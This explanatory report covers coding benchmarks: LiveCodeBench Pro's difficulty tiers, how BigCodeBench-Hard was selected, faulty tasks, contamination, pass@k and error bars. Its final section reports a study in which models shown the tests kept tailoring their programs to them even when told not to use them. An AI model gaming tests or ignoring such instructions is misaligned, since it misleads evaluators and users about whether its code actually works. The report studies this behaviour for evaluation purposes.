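| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

None of the 20 models solved any hard problems, so the hard tier could not distinguish between them. Ten also scored zero on the medium tier. Jain and colleagues had excluded hard problems from LiveCodeBench to avoid this, and it remained the better test for weaker models. The medium tier separated the top models more clearly than the easy tier did. o4-mini-high led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on easy problems and by 28 on medium ones.

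The rating in the last column accounts for each problem's difficulty, so it is less sensitive than a percentage to the mix of problems, but it still depends on how a model is run. OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for o4-mini with access to a terminal and several attempts per problem. Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-high one attempt and no tools, and it was rated 2116. In a separate experiment, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the rating of o4-mini at its medium setting from 1793 to 2334, but the model still solved none of the hard problems.

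Ratings have risen a lot since then. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page, which tracks published scores, lists 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Google now have newer models, which are probably stronger.

The zeros on the hard tier are probably out of date too. By the Elo formula, a model rated 2116 has a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so a score of zero was unsurprising in 2025. A model rated 2887 has a 34% chance of solving the same problem and about a 9% chance of solving one rated 3300, so it should solve at least some of the hard tier. These estimates are rough because models' performance varies so much across topics.

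Later papers do not always report results for the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives results only for easy and medium problems, from two newer sets of 166 problems (January to April 2025) and 167 problems (April to July 2025). The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a run without tools, in which the model could not open the images that a few problems link to. A percentage from LiveCodeBench Pro is therefore hard to interpret without the tier, the problem dates and the test set-up.

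*BenchEvolver* addresses the low ceiling differently, by making existing LiveCodeBench problems harder. A language model changes a problem's reference solution so that the original algorithm no longer works, then writes a new statement and tests to match. Automatic checks compare the new solution with a slow but simple program written from the statement alone, and people review the result. On the hard problems that went through this process, eight models' average score fell from 87.0% to 45.7%.

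The resulting benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, has 64 of these new problems and 27 difficult originals. Scores range from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 62.6% for GPT-5.5, a much wider spread than the same models show on the original problems. The ranking should be treated with some caution, because choosing problems that particular models fail puts those models at a disadvantage. Qwen-3.7-Max, which was not used to select the new problems, came last of the eight models on the original hard problems and second on the harder versions.

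## BigCodeBench-Hard, a test set chosen by difficulty

BigCodeBench's tasks don't come from contests, so they lack the ready-made difficulty labels that LiveCodeBench uses. In July 2024, a month after releasing the benchmark, the BigCode team chose 148 of its 1,140 tasks as BigCodeBench-Hard. The team wanted a subset that was harder, closer to what programmers ask for, and needed less computation to run. The hard subset needs less computation mostly because models generate fewer programs. According to the README in Ecosyste.ms, running the tests usually takes four to five minutes for the hard subset and six to seven for the full set.

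### From 1,140 tasks to 148

Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024) describes how the team built the test set. The team first looked for tasks that resemble real questions, following MixEval, an earlier method for choosing benchmark items that match what users ask. They ran the tasks and an archive of 10.4 million questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help, through an embedding model. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The team scaled each list to length one and took the dot product of pairs of lists to get a similarity score of at most 1.

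For each Stack Overflow query, the team retrieved the most similar tasks. After inspecting some matches by hand, it set the threshold at 0.7. Only 6,895 queries had a match above that, about one in 1,500, and together they matched 626 different tasks. The team then kept the tasks that met three further conditions:

1. The task requires more than two libraries. Every BigCodeBench task requires at least two.
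2. The reference solution is longer than 426 tokens, given as the average for the benchmark.
3. Fewer than half of the models on the leaderboard had solved the task.

Task 9, the bar chart of categories and values, uses three libraries and so meets the first condition. It fails the second because its solution has only six short lines.

The "tokens" in the second condition are almost certainly characters. In Hugging Face's *bigcodebench hard*, a copy of the subset's data, the shortest reference solution has 433 characters, which is equivalent to far fewer than 426 tokens. The longest solution in the full benchmark has about 1,810 characters, so the solutions could hardly average 426 tokens. The filter therefore admits much shorter programs than its description suggests.

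The copy also lists a matching Stack Overflow question for each hard task:

| Task | What the function must do | What the matching question is about | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | start a program, or restart it if it is already running | starting Notepad only if it is not already running | 0.71 |
| 19 | put the files in a folder into a zip archive, without subfolders | the same thing | 0.81 |
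| 92 | group data into clusters and plot them with their centres | plotting clusters and returning their centres | 0.84 |
| 82 | build a web application with a login page | a login form made with one of the same libraries | 0.85 |

Two texts can score just above 0.7 when they share a subject but describe different tasks. The person asking about Notepad wanted nothing to happen if the program was running, while task 17 requires a restart. Task 19 also shows that the library condition can be easy to meet, since its three libraries, `glob`, `zipfile` and `os`, all come with Python.

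The 992 tasks outside the subset are not all easy. The Stack Overflow match removed 514 of them regardless of difficulty, and the library and length conditions could remove a task that every model failed.

### The check against a private ranking

Models do much worse on the hard subset than on the full benchmark. *Seed-Coder* (2025), for example, reports that in the Complete version, Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 53.3% of the full set and 26.4% of the hard subset.

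The models also rank differently on the subset. The BigCode team suggested that GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 model did poorly on it because they might be overfitting to BigCodeBench's easy tasks. Both models came out before the benchmark, so they can't have trained on its tasks. They may have been better at easy tasks, or the 148 tasks the filters kept may have happened to suit them less well.

To check that the subset reflects what users need, the team compared it with SEAL-Coding, a private ranking by the data company Scale AI. Averaging the Complete and Instruct scores on BigCodeBench-Hard put four leading models in the same order as SEAL-Coding's Python ranking: GPT-4-Turbo Preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

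This match is weak evidence. Four models can come in 24 orders, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time, but the real chance is higher because the same models tend to do well on any two reasonable coding tests. With 148 tasks, a score near 30% has a standard error of almost four points, so models a few points apart could easily change places on a different set of similar tasks. The match also doesn't show which filters helped, or whether 148 tasks chosen only for their resemblance to Stack Overflow questions would have worked just as well.

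### Choosing tasks that models failed

The solve-rate condition biases the test set against the models whose results the team used. A model can fail a task because the task is hard or because of bad luck, such as misinterpreting one phrase or getting one function wrong. Selecting tasks with many failures therefore selects both hard tasks and tasks on which those models were unlucky.

Suppose ten equally able models attempt 1,024 tasks, and each model has a 50% chance of solving each task, independently of the others. No task is harder than any other. An evaluator who keeps only the tasks that fewer than half of the models solved would expect to get these:

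| Number of models that solved the task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 386 |
| Correct programs | 0 | 10 | 90 | 360 | 840 | 1,300 |

The ten models succeeded in 1,300 of their 3,860 attempts at the 386 tasks, so they average 33.7% on this "hard" set. An eleventh model of the same ability, which played no part in the selection, still has a 50% chance on every task and scores 50% on average. Its apparent 16-point advantage comes entirely from the selection.

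The bias in BigCodeBench-Hard is probably much smaller, because good and bad luck largely cancel out across many models. The leaderboard had 96 models when the team announced the subset. If 96 models like those in the example had taken part, they would average about 46% on the selected tasks, only four points below a newcomer. However, real models don't fail independently, because many are versions of one another or trained on similar data, so 96 of them may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent models.

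Real tasks also differ in difficulty, and a low solve rate usually means that a task is hard for other models too. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) rated the questions in six benchmarks using published results from more than 4,000 models per benchmark. They then tested Qwen3 models that had not contributed to the ratings, and accuracy fell steadily as the rated difficulty rose. If the ratings had reflected only the original models' bad luck, the new models would have done about equally well at every level.

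The solve rate also depends on which models are on the leaderboard. If 40 of the 96 models are strong and all solve a task that every weaker model fails, the task's solve rate is 42% and it counts as hard, even though it would not help distinguish the strong models from one another.

Finally, the condition favours models with unusual strengths. If two models each solve 300 of the 626 matched tasks, their scores on the hard set can still differ widely. Suppose one model solves only tasks that most other models also solve. The filter removes all of those, so the model scores zero on the hard set. If the other solves many tasks that most models fail, it gets credit for those that also meet the library and length conditions.

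Running the same models again would not remove the bias. The leaderboard uses greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, so a second run would mostly repeat the first run's mistakes. A better design would select tasks using one group of models and compare only other models on them. The leaderboard doesn't separate the models used for selection from the rest, although many of the newer models among the 163 listed by January 2025 had no part in it.

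### Why a hard subset collects faulty tasks

A task can also have a low solve rate because it is broken. If a test rejects every correct program, no model passes, and the task looks as hard as possible.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 50 of them with tests that no program can pass. Of the 950 sound tasks, 200 are hard enough that fewer than half of the models solve them. Selecting by solve rate keeps these 200 and all 50 faulty ones. Faulty tasks make up 20% of the hard set, up from 5% of the benchmark, and a perfect programmer would score 80%. The other two conditions may add to the problem, because a task with a long solution and several libraries has more places where a test, description or installed package can go wrong.

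Tests that are too weak let wrong programs pass, which raises a task's solve rate and makes the filter more likely to remove it. The hard set should therefore contain relatively few tasks with weak tests and relatively many with overly strict ones.

BigCodeBench has known faults of both kinds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, listed three suspect tasks in November 2024. The reference solution to task 111 failed its own tests when the institute ran it. Task 227 needed a sound-processing library that was missing from the test environment. In task 917, GPT-4o's program failed because it forecast 110.994 where the test expected 111.000.

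Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reviewed all 1,140 tasks. They had been using BigCodeBench to study debates in which one model proposes a program, another criticises it, and a third judges who is right. The judge often approved programs that then failed the tests, and the researchers traced many of these cases to the tasks. Some of the faults they describe are easy to see:

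- **Task 120** asks for a series of dates and describes both the start and end dates as included. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test requires nine.
- **Task 258** has a test that uses a constant called `DATA` without defining it, so every program fails.
- **Task 664** asks for a sales chart with shading to show variability, without specifying whether each product gets its own band. The test requires one band per product. On some systems, another test rejects every valid chart because it expects whole numbers where the plotting library produces decimals.
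- **Task 939** involves three files whose names all reduce to "txt". The test expects three files with that same name, which a folder cannot hold.

Other faults come from outside the code. The test for task 1005 uses a web address that no longer works. The maintainers acknowledge unreliable tests, network requests that time out, and "slightly biased instructions or overspecific test cases". They have asked users to help improve the tasks.

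Elasky and colleagues flagged 646 tasks, or 57% of the benchmark. A task could have more than one problem:

| Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The description has two or more reasonable readings | 552 |
| A test crashes or demands something impossible | 358 |
| The tests accept trivial or dummy programs | 243 |
| The description contradicts itself or misstates the input or output | 72 |
| The description gives away how to write the solution | 6 |

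These figures are less certain than the examples. Language models did most of the reviewing, and in this first stage they had a transcript of two models arguing about each task, which may have led them to see ambiguity where a programmer would not. The researchers checked the reviewers' judgements against a stronger model on only five tasks. But the process does detect real faults, since it independently found nine of the ten most discussed ones that users had reported on the project's GitHub page.

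Elasky and colleagues did not report how many of the flagged tasks are among the hard 148. The reasoning about solve rates suggests that over-strict tests are more common there, but no published count confirms it.

Studies that let models see the tests offer some indirect evidence. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) ran three large open models on BigCodeBench-Hard. Without feedback, the models solved between 27.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. Qwen3-235B, the weakest of the three, reached 63.8% after revising its programs over ten rounds using reports from the real tests. When it used tests it had written itself, it did not improve, and its final score was about 31 points lower.

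Menet and colleagues attribute this gap to ambiguous task descriptions, from which a model can't work out all the requirements in the real tests. They found almost no gap on a set of LeetCode problems, whose statements include sample inputs and outputs. Ambiguity is probably only part of the explanation, because real tests also help a model find ordinary mistakes, and a model may write poor tests even for a clear task. The study didn't include the other 992 tasks, so it can't show that the hard ones are more ambiguous.

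The simplest protection against faulty tasks is to examine the failures before publishing a hard set. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark about applying legal and other rules, filtered its hard set automatically and then validated it by hand. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran four combinations of model and coding software on every task and used a language model to judge whether the model or the task was at fault in each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that an earlier review of the instructions and tests had missed. In all, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 of the 731 original tasks. Hugging Face's announcement of BigCodeBench-Hard mentions manual inspection only for setting the similarity threshold.

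The announcement also raises the possibility of updating the subset as models improve. If the team reapplied the same rule without repairing any tasks, the faulty share would grow. In the example above, better models might leave only 50 sound tasks below the 50% line, along with all 50 faulty ones, so half of the new hard set would be faulty. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the original 148 tasks.

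### Contamination

Choosing tasks by difficulty doesn't keep them out of training data. All 1,140 tasks became public on 18 June 2024, with their reference solutions and tests. Only a model whose training data extends past that date could have seen them in the published benchmark, and it could have seen all of them. BigCodeBench has no later group of tasks for testing such a model.

The hard tasks are at least as exposed to web crawls as the rest. The BigCode team republished them as a separate dataset, and other users have made copies, so a crawl may find a hard task in more places than an easy one. The first filter also favoured tasks that resemble older Stack Overflow questions. Answers to those questions are common in training data, and some contain much of the code a task needs. The subset is therefore a better test of everyday programming than of unfamiliar problems.

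The low solve rates of July 2024 show that most models at that time couldn't solve these tasks, but they provide no evidence about models trained later, which had more opportunity to memorise the tasks. Memorisation can also raise the score on a hard set more than on an easy one. Suppose a model can solve 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones without memorisation, and it then memorises a random quarter of each set. Its score rises by 5 points on the easy tasks, to 85%, and by 17.5 points on the hard ones, to 47.5%. In practice the difference may be smaller, because long solutions are harder to memorise than short ones.

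Leaked tests could help even if a model had never seen the solutions. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models the hard tasks in the Instruct version, with and without the tests in the prompt. Across the models, pass@1 ranged from 15.5% to 24.4% without the tests and from 37.2% to 54.7% with all of them visible, including runs in which the researchers told the models not to use them. A model that remembers tests from training would probably gain less than one that sees them in the prompt. Still, the result shows how much useful information the tests contain, and they are as public as the solutions.

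According to the notes on BigCodeBench's leaderboard, model developers have "the responsibility to avoid data contamination". The leaderboard marks models whose developers have published the training data, so that outsiders can search it for the benchmark's tasks. For the other models, readers have to trust the developer, who may not know whether copies or paraphrases of the tasks got into the data.

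### Training on the easier tasks and testing on the hard ones

Researchers can also split tasks into training and test data by difficulty, much as others split LiveCodeBench problems by date. For BigCodeBench, the obvious choice would be to train on the 992 tasks outside the hard subset and test on the 148 in it. No published paper appears to have used this split.

Some studies come close:

- Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained a model to fix faulty programs on 900 BigCodeBench tasks, used 81 others to choose among versions of the model, and tested it on 127 more.
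- *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) used four-fifths of the benchmark for training and the rest for testing.
- *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) used the division into 148 and 992, but only to draw a sample of 100 tasks with the right proportion of hard ones.

None of these studies split training and test tasks by difficulty, but Choi and colleagues' test set may still be somewhat harder than average. They chose tasks for which they had faulty programs from several sources, including two language models, so each model must have failed every test task at least once.

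Splitting the tasks into 992 for training and 148 for testing would show whether a model can apply what it learned from mostly easier tasks to harder ones. This matters because easy training examples take less work to write and check. Results outside code are mixed. Kordi and colleagues divided each of six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. When the gap in difficulty was large, some models did worse than they had without any training. In one earlier study that Kordi and colleagues review, training on easy examples worked almost as well as training on hard ones, while in another the hardest examples gave the best results.

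*MetaLint* (2025), a study of linting, which means checking code for violations of good practice, offers a closer comparison. The researchers trained models on rules that are easy to check automatically, then tested them on harder ones. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B did worse on the hard rules and a small Llama model did slightly better. To improve transfer to the hard rules, the researchers then trained the models to prefer better answers to worse ones. Whether easy examples help may therefore depend as much on the training method as on the examples.

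The BigCodeBench split would also be an imprecise test of transfer to harder tasks. The 992 training tasks include the 514 that met every criterion for the test set except resembling a Stack Overflow question, and some of those may be as hard as any in the test set. A model that improved on the 148 test tasks could have learned from these hard training tasks instead of the easy ones.

The two groups of tasks also share conventions and libraries, besides the programming skill they require. Every task calls its function `task_func` and describes inputs, outputs and errors in much the same layout. A model could gain several points just by learning these conventions. Many tasks also use the same libraries. Of the first twelve hard tasks in Hugging Face's copy, seven import the plotting library matplotlib. Task 37 asks for a model that classifies rows of data and a bar chart showing which columns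 mattered most. The chart uses the same two plotting libraries as task 9, which is easier, so part of a solution to task 9 carries over almost directly. Learning to reuse that code is real learning, but it is closer to practising a routine than to getting better at hard problems.

A second training run could separate some of these effects. The researcher would train one copy of the model on easy BigCodeBench tasks and another on the same number of hard ones, then compare both copies with the untrained model on a separate group of hard tasks. If both improved equally, the gain would probably come from the shared format and libraries, or from skills the model can learn just as well from easy tasks. If the copy trained on hard tasks did better, the difference would show what the model did not learn from the easy ones. *DeonticBench* would make this comparison easier because it splits its validated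 hard problems between a held-out set and the training pool.

Even if a researcher keeps the 148 tasks out of the fine-tuning data, the base model's pretraining data may include them. Fine-tuning on the other 992 tasks, which have the same format, could make that earlier exposure more visible, as post-training did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments. The result would look like successful transfer. To rule this out, the researcher could start from a model whose training data ended before 18 June 2024.

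## What pass@1 measures

LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench both report pass@1, the probability that one generated program passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over problems. They estimate that probability differently, and chance can move either estimate by several points. Passing every test is also not quite the same as solving the problem.

### From counts to pass@k

pass@1 is a special case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Researchers at first estimated pass@k by generating exactly k programs per problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passed. This is noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval and OpenAI's Codex model, proposed a better method. They generated a larger number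 of programs, n, counted the c programs that passed, and calculated for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs picked at random are all wrong. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems. Chen and colleagues used n = 200.

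For k = 1, there are n ways to choose one program and n − c ways to choose a failing one, so

pass@1 = 1 − (n − c)/n = c/n

which is just the share of programs that pass. Here are three problems with ten programs each:

| | Correct out of 10 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Problem 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| Problem 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.665 |

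For problem 2, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and only one contains all five failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 1/252.

Calculating pass@5 from the average pass@1, as 1 − (1 − 0.5)⁵ = 0.97, gives a value that is far too high here, because the model never solves problem 3 however many attempts it gets. Chen and colleagues show that this formula is biased even for a single problem. For problem 2 it gives 0.969, which is too low.

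Recent papers such as *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still use the 2021 formula. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) misstates it by defining c as the number of correct programs among the k selected. The formula works only if c is the number of correct programs among all n.

Pass@1 is the relevant figure for someone who asks once and uses the answer. At large k, pass@k describes a model's potential more than its everyday usefulness. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem, and 70.2% when at least one of 100 programs had to be correct. To benefit from the 100 programs, a user would need the tests or some other way to find a correct one. Chen and colleagues found that a further-trained version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one program and 77.5% with at least one of 100. When they chose the one program out of 100 to which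 the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

### Ten samples or one greedy answer

In the LiveCodeBench README, Jain and colleagues specify ten programs per problem at a temperature of 0.2 and calculate pass@1 and pass@5 from them. The BigCodeBench leaderboard ranks models by "calibrated" pass@1, using one program per task generated with greedy decoding.

| | LiveCodeBench paper | BigCodeBench leaderboard |
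|---|---|---|
| Programs per problem | 10 | 1 |
| Choice of each token | random, at temperature 0.2 | always the most probable |
| Possible results for one problem | 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Added to the model's program | nothing | import lines and function header |

Ten samples give some information about reliability that a single answer cannot. One model might always solve the same half of the problems and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem on half of its attempts. Both would have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@5 scores would be 50% and about 97%, so trying again would greatly help a user of the second model but not a user of the first. With one greedy answer per problem, both models would pass some problems and fail others.

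Real models are somewhere in between. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran five models on BigCodeBench-Hard without visible tests. The models scored 15.5–24.4% at pass@1 and 29.1–37.2% at pass@5, so there are many tasks that a model usually fails but sometimes solves.

LiveCodeBench's low sampling temperature of 0.2 suits pass@1 better than pass@5. Chen and colleagues' 679-million-parameter Codex model scored best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8, because higher temperatures produce more varied programs and pass@100 requires only one to work. Five programs sampled at 0.2 are often nearly identical, so LiveCodeBench's pass@5 probably understates what five more varied attempts could achieve.

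A greedy score is based on one particular program per problem, not an average over the programs a model might produce. That program may be right where most sampled programs are wrong, or the reverse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true-or-false questions. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, it scores 67% on average with sampled answers and 75% when it always chooses the more probable answer.

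Greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable either. Results can change with the software version and the number of prompts processed together, according to the BigCodeBench README on Ecosyste.ms, which recommends processing one prompt at a time. Unstable tests also move results by about 0.5% between runs, or roughly six tasks in the full set, according to the project's package documentation. Some leaderboard entries don't use greedy decoding. In Klu's copy of the April 2025 results for the hard subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and o3-mini all ran at a temperature of 1.

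### What "calibrated" means

In BigCodeBench, "calibration" means a small repair to the model's program. According to EvalScope's documentation, the harness puts the task's import lines and function header in front of the program before running it. This differs from the statistical meaning, in which predictions are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

Task 13, one of the 148 hard tasks, asks for a function that downloads every file in a folder on a server. The prompt begins with import lines for `subprocess`, `ftplib` and `os`, and the header of `task_func`. A model might write a correct function but leave out `import ftplib`, perhaps because the line is already in the prompt. The program would then crash when it tried to contact the server. Calibration adds the missing line so that the program runs, but it doesn't fix a function that downloads the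 wrong files.

Without the repair, the score would partly measure how carefully a model follows formatting instructions. A strict evaluator could still count the omission as the model's mistake, since the Instruct prompt asks for self-contained code that starts with those lines. The 2024 package documentation describes both versions and calls the unrepaired one "original". A comparison of two BigCodeBench scores is fair only if both are calibrated or neither is.

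### How far chance can move a score

For a score p on n problems with one program each, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. A model that scores 80% on 175 problems, the number in LiveCodeBench's last few months, has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/175), or 3.0 points. The interval is 5.9 points either way, from about 74% to 86%. At 35% on the 148 tasks of BigCodeBench-Hard, it is 7.7 points either way, from about 27% to 43%. The full BigCodeBench gives a much tighter result. At 55% on 1,140 tasks, the interval is only 2.9 points either way.

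This calculation treats the problems as a random sample from a much larger population. Miller recommends this view of benchmarks because users care about the underlying skill rather than the particular questions. It fits LiveCodeBench fairly well, since the contest sites keep publishing similar problems, but BigCodeBench-Hard less well, because the BigCode team selected the tasks partly by how many models had failed them. The larger population there would have to be other tasks that would pass the same filters.

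*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance variation. Data noise comes from which problems happen to be in the benchmark, and prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same problem. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Generating more programs per problem reduces only the prediction noise.

Miller calculates that if a model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling K answers per problem reduces the variance to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value for one answer. Ten answers reduce it to 40%. On 175 problems, with an average score of 50%, the interval would shrink from ±7.4 points to ±4.7. Even with unlimited answers, it would not fall below ±4.3, because the data noise would remain.

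Ten programs for each of 175 problems make 1,750 results, but an evaluator can't treat these as 1,750 independent problems. That mistake would give an interval of only 1.9 points either way at a score of 80%. The correct method is to average the ten results for each problem and then calculate the standard error from the 175 averages.

LiveCodeBench probably gains less from its ten samples than Miller's example suggests, again because of the low temperature. It makes the ten programs for a problem similar, so the later ones add little to what the first one showed. Wang measured prediction noise and data noise on CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests whether models understand what a piece of code does. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

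For the same reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling one answer per question gives a variance of 1/4, the sum of 1/6 from prediction noise and 1/12 from data noise. At a temperature of zero, the prediction noise disappears but the data noise triples to 1/4, so the total doesn't change. BigCodeBench's greedy decoding therefore makes its results more repeatable but not more precise.

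### Comparing two models on the same problems

Comparing two models requires a different calculation. If the models answered different problems, their errors would be independent, and the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When both answer the same problems, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference. An evaluator can take advantage of this by comparing the models problem by problem.

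In this invented example, model A solves 140 of 175 problems and model B solves 128:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 120 | 20 |
| A fails | 8 | 27 |

Model A scores 80.0% and model B 73.1% on the same 175 problems, a difference of 6.9 points. The models agree on 147 problems, so the difference comes entirely from the other 28, of which only A passed 20 and only B passed 8. For each problem, the evaluator records +1 if only A passed, −1 if only B passed, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these values is 28/175 − (12/175)² = 0.155, which gives a standard error of √(0.155/175), or 3.0 points. The interval is 5.8 points either way, from about 1 to 13, so the lead is statistically significant. The formula for independent errors ignores the agreement between the models and gives a wider interval of 8.8 points either way, which includes zero.

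How much the paired comparison helps depends on how often the models succeed on the same problems. Wang, who also worked on LiveCodeBench, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, both are 3.0 points. Wang also calculated that, for two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many answers per problem.

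By Wang's rule, two models near 35% on BigCodeBench-Hard must score almost eight points apart to be reliably distinguished. In Klu's copy of the April 2025 results, the top five entries average between 35.10% and 35.80% over the Complete and Instruct versions. The first-place entry wrote 106 correct programs out of 296, and the fifth-place entry wrote 104. OpenAI's o3-mini appears twice among the five, and wrote one more correct program at medium reasoning effort than at high. The order of these five entries contains practically no information. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, makes the general point that two randomly sampled runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

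A paired comparison of two models requires each model's result on every problem, not just their overall percentages. LiveCodeBench's maintainers publish those results for the models they tested, and the BigCode team shares the generated programs.

### Wrong programs that pass

Error bars don't account for incorrect verdicts. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) checked LiveCodeBench's verdicts by taking programs by language models that had passed the benchmark's private tests and submitting them to LeetCode's own judging system. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

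These rates apply only to LeetCode problems, for which the LiveCodeBench team had to generate its own tests. The AtCoder problems come with the contests' real tests, which are probably stronger. In the 511-problem version, 43 of the 123 hard problems come from LeetCode. If a model passed half of the hard problems from each site, and 40% of its LeetCode passes were incorrect solutions but all its passes from other sites were correct, it would score 50% on the hard tier instead of 43%. That 7-point error is large, but much smaller than 40% of the score.

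LiveCodeBench's default test set has also become smaller. According to the README, Jain and colleagues removed many tests to make a faster version, `code_generation_lite`, whose results they describe as similar. The harness uses this version unless the evaluator adds the option `--not_fast`. Removing tests can only raise the score for the same programs or leave it unchanged, because a program that passes all the tests also passes those that remain. In *OJBench* (2025), another benchmark of contest problems, every model's pass rate fell as the researchers applied more of the available tests. Scores from the full and reduced LiveCodeBench test sets are therefore not strictly comparable.

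*EvalPlus Poster*, from the team behind HumanEval+, reports that HumanEval+ raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from under 10 to 764. Almost all the scores of 26 models dropped, by up to 23.1% with greedy decoding. That is much more than the 8% that Jain and colleagues mention for the same benchmark, which suggests that the size of the drop varies greatly between models.

Some newer methods look for inputs that expose a particular wrong program. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), a model searches for valid inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. It caught one wrong program that had passed every test in the benchmark, for a problem about removing neighbouring pairs from a list to maximise a total. *CodeHacker* (2026) found about 6,000 submissions in the CodeContests+ collection for which the original tests gave the wrong verdict.

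Weak tests distort pass@k more as k grows. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but each wrong program has a 5% chance of passing the tests. The problem adds 0.05 to the model's total at pass@1, 0.40 at pass@10, and 0.99 at pass@100, which is almost full credit.

Zheng and colleagues submitted programs for LiveCodeBench Pro to the contest sites' judges instead of writing their own tests, because good test sets are hard to build. Each contest problem in *VeriContest* (2026) comes with a formal specification and a machine-checked proof that a reference program satisfies it. Unlike tests, which cover only a sample of inputs, the proof covers every valid input. But the specification can be incomplete, so at least two experts review each problem, and the researchers check that the specification rules out known wrong outputs.

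### Correct programs that fail

Faulty tests also reject correct programs. LiveCodeBench's maintainers keep a public list of problems that have erroneous tests or that a computer can't grade reliably. Time limits have a smaller effect, which Jain and colleagues put at under half a point, although an overloaded computer can increase it. BigCodeBench also counts a program that runs out of time or memory as a failure, so its package documentation advises against running 64 tests at once on a machine with four processor cores.

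*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in its own grading system for a different set of programming tasks, in which models rebuild old software. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. These proportions may not be typical, because people investigate surprising failures, while wrong programs that pass go unnoticed.

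The researchers also point out that if several separately written programs agree with one another but not with the stored answer, the answer is probably wrong. This check would be worth running on BigCodeBench, where Elasky and colleagues flagged more than half of the tasks. However, Klu reports that eleven human experts averaged 97% on a sample of BigCodeBench tasks, which would be hard to achieve if a large share of the sample had tests no program could pass. The sample may have had fewer faulty tasks than the full benchmark, or the experts may have had information that models don't get.

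### Programs written to fit the tests

A program can also pass because the model that wrote it had seen the tests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that models did much better on BigCodeBench-Hard with the tests in the prompt. They compared five conditions: no tests, all the tests, about half the tests, all the tests with an instruction not to use them, and about half the tests with the same instruction.

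Pass@5 rose to between 57.4% and 72.3% when all the tests were visible. Telling the models to ignore the tests did not remove the advantage, and some models did better with that instruction than without it. Showing only half of the tests reduced the gain but didn't remove it. When the researchers read samples of the code, the most common pattern was a model refining its program to match what the tests checked.

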